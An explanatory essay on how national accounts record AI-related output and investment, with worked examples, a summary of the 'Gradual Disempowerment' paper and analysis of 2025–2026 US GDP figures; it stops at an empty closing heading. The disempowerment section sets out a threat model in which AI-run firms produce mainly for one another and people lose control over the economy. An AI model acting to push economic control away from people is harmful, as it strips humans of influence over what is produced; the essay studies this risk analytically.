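# Measuring how much economic output serves human welfare

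## What national accounts count, and why output and welfare can part

National accounts are the tables in which a country's statisticians record what its economy produced over a period, who earned income from producing it, and how the output was used. Most countries follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), last revised in 2025. The best-known total in the accounts is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services produced in a country in a period, before subtracting the wear and ageing of capital. Finance ministries use GDP to plan budgets, and central banks use it to judge whether demand is above or below what the economy can sustainably produce. Newspapers and politicians use it as a score of how well a country is doing.

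That last use is the disputed one, because GDP measures production, and production can grow without making people better off. Economists have made this point since the first official estimates. It has become more pressing because investment in AI now drives a good deal of economic growth, and because some writers foresee firms run by AI producing mainly for one another. A very small economy is a useful starting point for seeing what the existing figures could show about an economy like that.

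### Three routes to one total

A simple example has three firms and no government or foreign trade. A farm, which buys nothing from anyone, grows wheat and sells it to a mill for $100. The mill sells flour to a bakery for $180, and the bakery sells bread to households for $300.

| Firm | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $70 | $30 |
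| Mill | $180 | $100 | $80 | $50 | $30 |
| Bakery | $300 | $180 | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| Total | $580 | $280 | $300 | $200 | $100 |

Total sales come to $580, but that figure counts the wheat three times, once on its own, once in the flour and once in the bread. The production approach to GDP avoids this by summing value added, which is the value of each producer's output minus the goods and services from other producers that it used up. The total is $300. The expenditure approach counts only spending by final buyers, which here is the $300 spent on bread. The income approach adds the $200 in wages and $100 in profits that production generated, which also gives $300.

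The three totals must be equal. One firm's purchase from another is the other firm's sale, so the two cancel and only the value of the bread remains. Whatever a firm receives and does not pay to its suppliers goes to its workers or remains as profit. In a real economy, statisticians estimate each total from different surveys and tax records, add taxes on production to the income total, and publish the small remaining discrepancy.

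### Final, gross and real

The wheat and the flour are intermediate consumption, meaning goods and services that a producer uses up within the period to make something else. Besides raw materials, the European definition in *Intermediate Consumption (P.2)* includes what a firm uses for accounting, data processing and security. How a product counts therefore depends on the buyer's purpose. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that a household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, while AI services that firms use in their work are intermediate inputs.

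Final demand is the sum of household and government consumption, investment and net exports, and it equals GDP. Investment, or capital formation, is spending on assets used in production for more than a year, including software and research. Suppose the bakery buys a $50 oven from a fourth firm, which buys no inputs, pays $30 in wages and keeps $20 as profit. Because the oven will last more than a year, accountants do not deduct its price from the bakery's value added, and GDP rises from $300 to $350. If the bakery had spent the $50 on fuel instead, its value added would have fallen by $50, the fuel supplier's would have risen by $50, and GDP would have stayed at $300.

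Nobody eats more bread this year in either case. The oven may well lead to more bread later, but the $50 enters GDP now, even if the oven never produces any.

If the oven lasts ten years and wears evenly, it loses $5 of value a year, a loss called depreciation. Subtracting depreciation from GDP gives net domestic product (NDP), which is $345 here if nothing else wears out. In a draft of the 2025 SNA, the United Nations held that value added should be measured net of depreciation, because wear is a cost of production.

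Price changes complicate comparisons of output over time. Suppose the $300 bought 100 loaves at $3 each, and a year later the bakery sells 102 loaves at $3.30, taking in $336.60. Nominal output, which uses each year's own prices, has grown by 12.2%. Real output, which values both years' loaves at $3, has grown by 2%. This calculation is easy because the quality of the loaves hasn't changed. AI services often improve quickly with no change in price, and Coyle and Poquiz warn that standard price indexes can then miss the improvement.

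### Who buys and who consumes

Accountants also sort the participants into sectors: households, companies, government and the rest of the world. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts (SNA)* describes how the accounts follow income from production, through taxes and transfers, to these sectors, and then to what each sector consumes, saves or invests. The sectors matter here because companies can also earn income and buy things, but only households consist of people living their lives.

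Households also consume services they do not buy, such as teaching in state schools and nursing in public hospitals. The European Parliament and Council's *Transactions in Products and Non-Produced Assets* therefore lists "final consumption expenditure" and "actual final consumption" separately. If a family spends $40,000 in a year and the government spends $10,000 on that family's schooling and medical care, the family's final consumption expenditure is $40,000 and its actual final consumption is $50,000. GDP is the same either way, because the second measure only reassigns the $10,000 from the government to the family. Defence and policing still count as government consumption, because their use cannot be attributed to particular families.

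Household income can be adjusted in the same way. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) proposes quoting household disposable income, adjusted for these social transfers, alongside GDP as a guide to economic welfare. This measure usefully leaves out the bakery's oven, but it still values a hospital stay at its cost, which may be far from its benefit to the patient.

### What GDP was for

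At the start of the Great Depression, the US government had no reliable official figure for how much the economy had shrunk. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette sponsored a resolution directing the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette thought higher federal spending was a key to recovery and wanted data to help allocate it. The department brought in Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, to run the study.

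The revised estimates in *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) put the income that the economy produced at $83.0 billion in 1929 and $39.4 billion in 1932, a fall of 53%. Income paid out to individuals fell by 40%. Prices fell too, and Kuznets estimated, with many cautions about the price data, that the purchasing power of those payments fell by perhaps 25%.

John Maynard Keynes supplied the theory that let governments use such figures to decide how much to spend. Using Kuznets's data, he put the American multiplier, the rise in total income for each extra dollar of outside spending, at about 2.5. At that rate, a government facing a shortfall of £100 billion would need to spend an extra £40 billion, according to *GDP*, an article by the think tank Policy Research in Macroeconomics. James Meade and Richard Stone then built the first linked set of accounts on double-entry principles,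 which van de Ven (2022) calls a landmark. The first international System of National Accounts (SNA) followed in 1953. For managing a slump, it hardly matters whether the extra output does people much good, because producing it puts idle workers back to work either way.

Kuznets expected people to use national income figures to judge welfare. He was responsible for the text of the original Senate report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which contains the sentence that critics of GDP have quoted ever since, that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national ...". The surrounding passages, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics reprints, give the reasons. The estimates left out the unpaid work of family members. A single number also suggests more precision than what it measures has, and opposing social groups will use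 it because oversimplification wins arguments. Kuznets wrote that it takes "a host of 'ifs'" to infer a 30% fall in welfare from a 30% fall in national income, or to conclude that a country with twice the income of another is twice "as well off".

This warning concerned inference, and Kuznets still thought national income was relevant to welfare. He wanted consumers' welfare to guide the definitions, and preferred net measures for that reason. He was concerned that the total depends on choices a reader may not know about. For instance, the figures published in 1934 excluded about $2.7 billion of rent that non-farm homeowners in effect paid to themselves in 1930, which statisticians now include in GDP. More than a decade after those figures, in *Problems of Interpretation*, Kuznets (1946) still insisted that readers examine which activities an estimate covers, and how it separates gross from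 net product, before interpreting it.

Official statisticians have continued to warn against using GDP to measure wellbeing. An early United Nations draft of the 2025 SNA recorded their routine advice that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of wellbeing". The United Nations softened this to "limitations" in a later draft, but acknowledged the criticism that using GDP to measure wellbeing leads to poor policy.

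### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

For most of the period since Kuznets's 1934 warning, output was still a tolerable rough guide to welfare, because growth in output usually brought growth in wages and household spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if that stops. It cites US consumer spending, which has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of US GDP, which has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. In the paper's example, growers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because drinkers have money, and drinkers have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

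Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has done more than deliberate acts such as boycotts and strikes to keep production in line with what people want. They argue that AI could undo this tie between production and human wants. They do not claim that the tie always leads to good results, and note that human trafficking also meets human demand.

In this argument, AI becomes able to do nearly any cognitive task, so displaced workers cannot simply move up to harder ones, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Competition pushes firms to adopt it. Firms can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and human labour is subject to payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. People who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, which speeds up the change. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and households'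 purchasing power shrinks too unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale. Meanwhile, firms hand more decisions about investment and suppliers to AI systems. Production follows demand, and less and less of that demand comes from people. Rising pay in the meantime would not be much reassurance, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete.

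GDP need not fall at any point in this. The bread economy shows how, with prices held constant and profits stated before depreciation:

| | With one oven | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Bread bought by households | $300 | $300 |
| Machines bought by firms | $50 | $700 |
| GDP | $350 | $1,000 |
| Wages | $230 | $150 |
| Dividends paid to households | $70 | $150 |
| Profit kept by firms | $50 | $700 |
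| Household consumption share of GDP | 86% | 30% |
| Labour share of GDP | 66% | 15% |

Output has nearly tripled, but households eat what they ate before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while losing their say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, the households' $300 of bread would shrink, because automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because producers no longer find it worthwhile to supply human necessities.

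The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from wages to spending. Households also own companies, so if the automated firms paid out all their profits and the owners spent the money, the labour share could fall to zero without changing the consumption share. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, so the more pessimistic version of their argument also requires that profits stay inside firms or go to a few owners who reinvest nearly everything. The consumption share can also fall for harmless reasons, as when a country spends a decade building power stations. Its level depends partly on how statisticians classify spending. US household spending includes most medical care, whereas British statisticians record most of theirs under government, so the US figure of 70% is not a benchmark for other countries.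 These points don't refute the argument, but the two ratios cannot settle it alone, and Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to show an economic transformation only after long lags.

### Use, income and lives

The automated bread economy leaves three questions unanswered, and each needs its own evidence. One is what the $700 of machines are for. They might be ovens that will bake bread for the next decade, or they might make machines that make more machines. The machines' price and GDP are the same in either case.

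Output and welfare can also differ because of who receives the income. Households got $300 and firms kept $700, which shareholders legally own but cannot spend until the firms pay it out or the shareholders sell their stakes. Kuznets kept two totals in 1934 because of this gap, which he illustrated with a corporation that has a net product of $1,000,000, pays out $900,000 and retains the rest. A household total also doesn't show which households gained or lost. Between 1929 and 1932, labour income fell by 40% and property income by 30%. In the basic industries where Kuznets could separate salaries from wages, salaries fell by 41% and wages by 60%.

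Even a complete record of everyone's income and purchases would not show whether lives improve. For example, a parent who used to bake at home takes a job and buys the family's bread instead. GDP rises by the new wage and by the baker's work. The family eats the same bread and has more money but less time. Whether it is better off depends on what the job is like and what the hours at home were worth.

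## Whether the accounts can tell machine-to-machine production from consumption

A draft of the 2025 SNA, in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), states that corporations do not "engage in final consumption", with one exception for central banks. Because of this rule, accountants could separate the $300 of bread from the $700 of machines in the automated bread economy. Anything an AI-run firm buys must be recorded in another category, and that category determines whether the purchase adds to GDP.

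### Why companies have no final consumption

The rule follows from the definition of final consumption. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the draft introduction to the 2025 SNA, defines it as the use of goods and services to satisfy the needs or wants of households or the community. For accounting purposes, a company buys things only to produce with them or to hold them as assets. Its purchases are therefore either intermediate consumption, like the bakery's fuel, which nets out of GDP, or investment (capital formation), like the oven, which counts toward GDP. Capital formation also includes stocks of unused materials and valuables such as gold and paintings.

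Machine-to-machine production is output that automated firms sell to other automated firms, with no person as the immediate user. Under this rule, none of it can count as consumption in the accounts.

The exception for central banks hardly weakens the rule, because the beneficiaries are still people. Singh (2025) explains in slides on the revision that a central bank provides services such as financial stability to society as a whole. Statisticians value these services at cost and record them as the bank's own final consumption.

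A company's purchase can also count as household consumption if the company gives it to employees as pay, which can't happen in a firm with no employees. If a firm gives employees cars that they drive mostly outside work, accountants treat the cars as wages in kind, which raises both household income and household consumption. Protective clothing and tools are intermediate consumption, because employees need them to do the job. Reclassifying 10 units of spending from intermediate consumption to wages in kind raises GDP by 10, although the firm's costs are the same.

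The accounts classify a purchase by who owns it, regardless of whether a person or a machine decided to buy. Groceries that an AI assistant orders on a family's account count as household consumption, while flour it orders for a bakery counts as intermediate consumption. The accounts have no category for a non-human consumer, although some recent theory allows for one. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out a model in which artificial systems can count as having welfare of their own, but it does not claim that any current system does.

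### One purchase of computing, recorded two ways

Suppose an AI company buys $10 million of computing from a data-centre operator that has no suppliers of its own. Such purchases are common. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, report that several AI developers own no large data centres and so rent computing from cloud companies.

The company might use the computing to answer extra queries from business customers, who pay a flat monthly fee. Its revenue stays the same and its costs rise by 10, so its value added falls by 10. The operator's value added rises by 10, and GDP does not change. If the company raised its fees to cover the cost, its customers' value added would fall instead, and GDP would still not change. GDP would rise only if a final buyer paid more, for example if a household bought a chatbot subscription.

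The company might instead use the computing to train a model that it expects to use for several years. The computing is again an input that the company uses up, but this time the company has also made a lasting asset. Accountants record the model as the company's output and, because the company keeps it, also as investment. Without a market price, they can value the model at what it cost to make, which is 10 here.

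| Change caused by the purchase | Answering queries | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator's value added | +10 | +10 |
| AI company's output | 0 | +10 |
| AI company's inputs | +10 | +10 |
| AI company's value added | −10 | 0 |
| Investment | 0 | +10 |
| GDP | 0 | +10 |

The same servers could do both jobs on the same day. The 10 enters GDP in the year of training, even if nobody ever queries the model. If customers later pay for its answers, accountants record that revenue as separate output, much as they treat making a film and later selling copies as two stages of production.

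The new standard contains little about AI services specifically. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft chapter on digitalisation, describes cloud computing as primarily an input to other production. One respondent complained that the chapter's section on AI did not explain AI services. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the editors proposed adding AI services to the examples of services that cloud computing helps to produce. Statisticians still have to apply the general rule to each type of buyer.

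### Software, research and models as assets

Trained models count as investment because accountants have repeatedly widened what they accept as an asset. The 1993 SNA added computer software, and the 2008 SNA added research and development. The 2025 SNA added data, explicitly classified AI systems as a kind of software, and encouraged countries to publish a separate figure for them. If a developer builds a database solely to train one model and cannot reuse it, statisticians may include the database's cost in the value of the model.

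Each extension raises measured GDP without anyone producing more. Suppose a firm pays its own programmers 10 to write a program that it will use for years. Under the older rules, the program did not count as output, so the wages reduced the firm's profit and value added did not change. Under the present rules, the program counts as 10 of output even though the firm does not sell it, and value added rises by 10. Statisticians usually revise earlier years to match, so such changes affect the level of GDP more than its growth rate. But the growth rate also changes if firms are spending a rising share of their money on the newly included assets, as they have been with AI.

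Valuing research at cost also means that failed projects can count as investment. If a laboratory spends 10 on each of five research projects and only one produces anything useful, statisticians can record all 50 as investment. The draft that the UK Statistics Authority published allows this, since costs may include "the cost of unsuccessful R&D". Research that clearly brings its owner no economic benefit is supposed to be recorded as intermediate consumption, but statisticians working from survey totals can rarely identify it.

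The accounts treat training people differently from training a model. When an employer pays for a staff course, the cost is intermediate consumption. The United Nations reasons that acquiring knowledge is not production, although teaching is, because nobody can do the learning on the student's behalf. A firm that moves 10 from staff courses to training a model therefore adds 10 to GDP without changing its total spending. Some users of the accounts object to this treatment, and the draft encourages countries to compile an extended account that treats human skills as an asset.

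The one-year test is also hard to apply when technology changes quickly. Strictly, a model that its developer expects to withdraw after eight months is not an asset, and its training costs should be deducted from output as intermediate inputs. But some of the research behind it may carry over to the next model, and that part would count as investment. Data raises the same difficulty. The United Nations advises statisticians to treat short-lived data as an intermediate input where they can, but accepts that they may have to count all of it as investment, which it acknowledges overstates value added.

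Contract terms can also matter. If a bakery pays 10 for AI software on monthly terms, the payment nets out of GDP. If it pays 10 for a three-year licence and takes on the risks and rewards of owning it, the licence is an asset and GDP rises by 10 in the year of purchase. For practical reasons, the draft also counts one-year licences that renew automatically as assets. Renting a server is less of a problem because the server counts as investment once, and the contract only determines whether the investment is the operator's or the user's.

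### Gross output and GDP

Gross output is the value of everything that producers make, including what other producers use up, so it equals GDP plus intermediate consumption. In the bread economy without ovens, gross output was $580 and GDP was $300. Gross output rises whenever a product passes through more producers. Suppose five AI firms form a chain in which each buys the service of the firm before it, adds 2 of value and sells the result. Their sales are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which total 30, while their value added totals 10. If the five merged into a single establishment that did the same work, gross output would fall to 10 and value added would still be 10.

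Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis show the same thing for AI software with three cases in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025). In the first, a telecommunications company pays a developer $100 for customer-service software, which the developer makes with $20 of inputs from other firms. In the second, the company builds the software itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming. In the third, a developer rents an AI code generator for three months at $25 and uses it to write custom software that it sells for $100.

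| Case | Gross output | Intermediate consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company buys the software | $120 | $20 | $100 |
| Company builds the software itself | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Developer writes software with a rented AI tool | $125 | $25 | $100 |

The $25 measures only what the developer paid for the code generator. As Highfill and colleagues point out, if the tool makes the developer more productive, the gain should appear in the developer's profit, and nobody can separate it from profit earned in other ways.

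Gross output is a poor measure of how much an economy makes, because two automated firms could each sell the other 200 worth of services a year, adding 400 to gross output and nothing to GDP. These sales would still appear in the supply and use tables, which list what each industry makes and who buys it, including each industry's intermediate purchases. A statistician looking for a rise in trade between automated firms would start there, but the US tables currently combine AI software with other software, so the rise would be hard to isolate.

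### An example economy

The effects are easier to follow in an economy with no foreign trade or government, where prices are constant and AI services are the only thing that firms buy from one another and use up. Households spend everything they receive, and firms spend the profit they keep on new assets.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 80 | 80 |
| Investment | 20 | 120 |
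| **GDP** | **100** | **200** |
| Depreciation | 10 | 70 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Dividends | 20 | 30 |
| Profit kept by firms, before depreciation | 20 | 120 |
| AI services sold between firms | 10 | 500 |
| Gross output | 110 | 700 |
| Household consumption share | 80% | 40% |

GDP grows 8% a year and doubles in nine years. Households earn and consume 80 at both dates, but by the second date their wages are lower and their dividends higher. All of the growth in GDP is investment.

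Trade in AI services grows fifty-fold and adds nothing to GDP. Software agents cannot inflate GDP just by rapidly selling each other services that the buyer uses up straight away, although this is a common worry about automated economies. The worry is better founded for durable goods and anything that accountants treat as durable. If firms bought a tenth of the 500 as multi-year licences, Year 10 investment would be 170, GDP would be 250, and the household consumption share would be 32%, even if the software and the people using it were exactly the same.

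Even so, the accounts separate consumption from investment. The consumption figures, unlike the GDP total, show that households consume no more in Year 10 than in Year 1.

### What the investment is for

The accounts are much less informative about the 120 of investment. As with the machines in the bread economy, the table for Year 10 would be the same whether the 120 was spent on ovens and medical equipment that doubled household consumption by Year 20, or on data centres and chip factories that mainly served one another and left consumption at 80.

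More detailed tables would help somewhat. National accountants divide investment by type of asset, which separates houses from computers, and they can also divide it by the industry that buys the asset. But the same server can be used to process a patient's scan in the morning and to design another server in the afternoon, and its owner may not know in advance how it will be used. The type of buyer can also mislead. A laptop counts as consumption if a household buys it for its own use and as investment if a company buys it, even if the company uses it to run a helpline for the public.

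An economist might reply that investment is postponed consumption. Nobody pays 120 for machines without expecting to earn it back, and on this view the earnings must ultimately come from selling something to people. Part of this reasoning appears in the SNA draft, which ties the value of an original, such as a program or a film, to the receipts its owner expects from using it.

This reply is right about most past investment, but it depends on who the later customers are. A chip factory can earn its money back from data centres, which earn theirs from firms designing new chip factories, for as long as all of them keep expanding. Shareholders may become richer on paper, and any one of them can sell shares to buy more bread, but households as a group cannot increase their consumption this way because the economy produces only 80 of consumer goods. They would consume more only if firms made more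 for them, and the Year 10 figures do not show whether firms will.

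## Business investment in AI counted as final demand

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts this at roughly 2½% of GDP, already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Almost all of it counts as investment, so it is part of final demand, just as a family's groceries are. But it adds much less than $840 billion to US GDP because most of the equipment is imported.

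### A data centre in the expenditure accounts

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre. Accountants sort the spending by type of asset. The building counts as a structure, the servers (including their chips) and networking gear count as information-processing equipment, and the software counts as intellectual property, as research does. If the company also buys the site from another American owner, the price of the land adds nothing to GDP, because nobody produced the land.

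| Item | Spending ($ million) | Imported | Adds to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Servers and chips | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Networking equipment | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Software | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 33 |

The first three rows use Furman's assumed import shares of about 10% for construction, close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment. The other figures are illustrative.

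GDP includes net exports, which are exports minus imports. If the company buys a $30,000 chip from a foreign manufacturer, investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change. Subtracting the import doesn't lower GDP because it removes foreign output already included in investment. If an American factory had made the chip from American inputs, GDP would have risen by the full $30,000.

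This creates a problem for the household consumption share, which may not change when firms invest more in imported equipment. Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100, of which households consume 80 and firms invest 20. If firms then import chips worth 10, investment rises to 30, net exports fall to −10, and GDP is still 100. The household consumption share stays at 80%, although firms are buying 50% more equipment. A country could import many machines without changing this ratio, at least until the machines began producing or the foreign suppliers wanted goods in return.

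The import offset may also be too large. Many of the chips are American designs made in Asian factories. Suppose a US company pays a factory in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $30,000 to an assembler in Mexico, which ships the finished server to Texas. The $20,000 difference is American output and should appear as an export. If statisticians miss that export but still subtract the full $30,000 as part of the imported server, measured GDP is $20,000 too low. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy warn of this error and add that statisticians may misclassify some servers as intermediate inputs.

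### The third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published on 25 November. Output rose about 1.1% over the three months, and the annual rate is the growth that would result if that pace lasted a year. In October, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put the annual rate at 3.4%.

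| Annual rate of change | October estimate | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Consumer spending plus private fixed investment, real | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Prices of goods and services that US residents buy | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The most widely quoted figures for the parts of GDP come from the October release, so they predate the revision. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) listed growth of 3.8% in consumer spending, 12.7% in business investment, 37.4% in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software. These are also annual rates, so spending on information-processing equipment rose by about 8% within the quarter.

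The import offset was large. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that net trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth in the October figures, while inventory building added 1.6 points. BEA had estimated investment in information-processing equipment mainly from import data, so an error in those data would affect both investment and imports and leave GDP roughly unchanged.

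Software accounted for much of November's upward revision to investment, mainly because of new price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). A price revision can change real growth even when the spending figures stay the same. If firms' spending on software rises from $100 to $110 and statisticians think prices rose 10%, real investment has not grown. If they later decide prices rose only 4%, the same $110 represents real growth of almost 6%. Across the whole economy, BEA raised growth in current dollars by 0.6 percentage points and real growth by 0.9, so roughly a third of the revision to real growth came from prices. Coyle and Poquiz's warning about price indexes for AI services therefore applies to the investment figures too.

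The 4.3% estimate of third-quarter GDP growth may change again, since BEA plans to publish a third estimate on 23 December. Revisions between the first and second estimates averaged 0.5 percentage points in either direction from 1999 to 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). Later revisions can be just as large. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, which BEA then raised to 2.2%.

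### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

Furman calculated in September 2025 that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (reported in Hill 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*). S&P Global estimated a similarly large contribution to growth from this investment, but Carpinelli and colleagues estimated a much smaller one using the same national accounts.

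| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, quoted by Hill | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software, before subtracting imports | 92% of GDP growth |
| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Data centres and high-tech spending, before subtracting imports | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | About 20% of GDP growth |
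| Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Value added in technology industries | About 40% of GDP growth |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Simulated effect of extra data-centre spending | GDP 0.3% higher |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | The same, with the stock-market boom | GDP 0.6% higher |

Much of the gap comes from imports. Suppose GDP rises by 2, with technology investment up 1.5, technology imports up 1.2 and everything else up 1.7. Dividing 1.5 by 2 attributes 75% of growth to technology. Subtracting the imports first leaves 0.3, or 15%. The 75% calculation also understates growth in the rest of the economy, which appears to be 0.5 (2 minus 1.5) instead of 1.7 because the technology imports are still subtracted from it.

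Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before they subtracted imports, and about 0.3 points after. Consumer spending contributed 0.4 points, so subtracting imports put it ahead of technology investment. This matters for claims like Renaissance Macro Research's, reported by Fortune (2025), that data centres had overtaken consumers as a source of growth in 2025. However, the Bank of Italy comparison somewhat overstates consumers' relative contribution, because it subtracts imports from technology investment but not from household spending, which also includes many imported goods.

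A share of growth can also be misleading when growth is close to zero. Carpinelli and colleagues used figures in which GDP fell at a 0.6% rate in that first quarter, so technology's positive contribution of 0.3 points could not be expressed as a meaningful share of growth. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing that BEA has since revised the quarter to growth of 0.1%. If the technology contribution were still 0.3 points, it would be 300% of growth.

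The estimate also depends on which categories economists substitute for AI, since official US data have no category for it, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) points out. Information-processing equipment and software include an accountant's laptop and a shop's payroll program, but exclude the data-centre building. Technology value added includes sales of computing from existing data centres, which helps explain why it gives a higher figure than investment minus imports. It also includes much ordinary computer work, and measuring the AI sector alone would need a separate set of tables.

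Finally, a contribution to growth does not measure what would have happened without the boom. Furman said of the 2025 calculation that it was "probably not the case" that the economy would otherwise have stood still. Without the data centres, interest rates would probably have been lower and Americans would have invested more in property. In the Buyside Digest interview *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman also described an effect in the opposite direction, with the strong stock market encouraging consumers to spend.

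### Furman's simulation

By November 2026 Furman had tried to estimate these indirect effects with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Furman ran it with and without the spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above the 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

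Furman assumed that 75% of this was imported, or about 1% of GDP, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, GDP also ended up about 0.3% higher, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower. The indirect effects must therefore have roughly cancelled out. Builders and electricians spend their wages, which raises demand, but the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which reduce other investment. A 0.3% gain over a little more than two years adds just over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

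Adding the stock-market boom raises the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment. Much of the addition probably comes from the wealth effect, people's tendency to spend more when their assets gain value. For example, if households spent an extra three cents a year for each dollar of added share wealth, a $3 trillion gain would raise their spending by $90 billion, or a little under 0.3% of GDP. Unlike a server purchase, this spending is household consumption, but mainly by people who own shares. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. If both booms ended, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

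The results depend on the assumptions, and Furman describes FRB/US as one model, "not the definitive truth". Trade data suggest that the import share could be above 75%, which would make the effect on GDP even smaller. People in the simulation form expectations from past patterns, so they don't spend more in anticipation of AI making them richer.

The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from AI, though this is probably a minor omission so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge that AI's effects on aggregate productivity still appear small, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect large and lasting effects later. They also find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Together with more expensive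 software, this has raised headline inflation, so households are already paying some of the cost of the boom.

### What shrank, and what that means for people

Other investment has fallen while data centres have grown. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% after adjusting for building costs. Factory construction fell 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the October figures, its sixth decline in seven quarters.

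Data centres may have caused only part of this. The economy was already near full employment with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so interest rates might have been high anyway. Mortgage rates were 7.32% in late October, which Lichtenberg notes is slightly below their fifty-year average.

The decline in housing still matters because a house serves its residents from the day they move in. If a country builds $10 billion less housing and $10 billion more data centres, total investment stays the same, but the benefit to households becomes less certain.

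A rising investment share is still weak evidence that an economy is turning away from people, because the usual purpose of investment is later consumption. Suppose households normally consume 80 and firms invest 20, and for five years the split is 75 and 25. Households give up 25 in all. If investment then returns to 20 and the additional equipment yields 2.5 of consumer goods a year, they have recovered the loss after ten years and are better off from then on. (This ignores wear, which is fast for AI chips.)

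For now, American households are consuming more while firms invest more, unlike households in the earlier example economy. Household spending is around 70% of GDP, so its 3.8% growth in the third quarter contributed about 2.7 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. In the most recent months, September and October, Brown reports that real consumer spending was flat, though two flat months could easily be noise. In late November, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cited a forecast that combined growth in consumer spending and private fixed investment would slow from 5.8% to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

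Data on who uses a data centre's computing would be better evidence. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, and running it costs about $0.2 million, so a rack in constant use pays for itself within a year. The researchers expect sales of computing to add about as much to GDP as the investment does, because they assume that a large share goes directly to final uses. Final uses include both a family paying for a chatbot and an AI company renting the rack to train its next model. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data that divide computing precisely between final and intermediate use, and even that division would put the family and the AI company in the same group.

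## Depreciation of AI hardware and the gap between gross and net product

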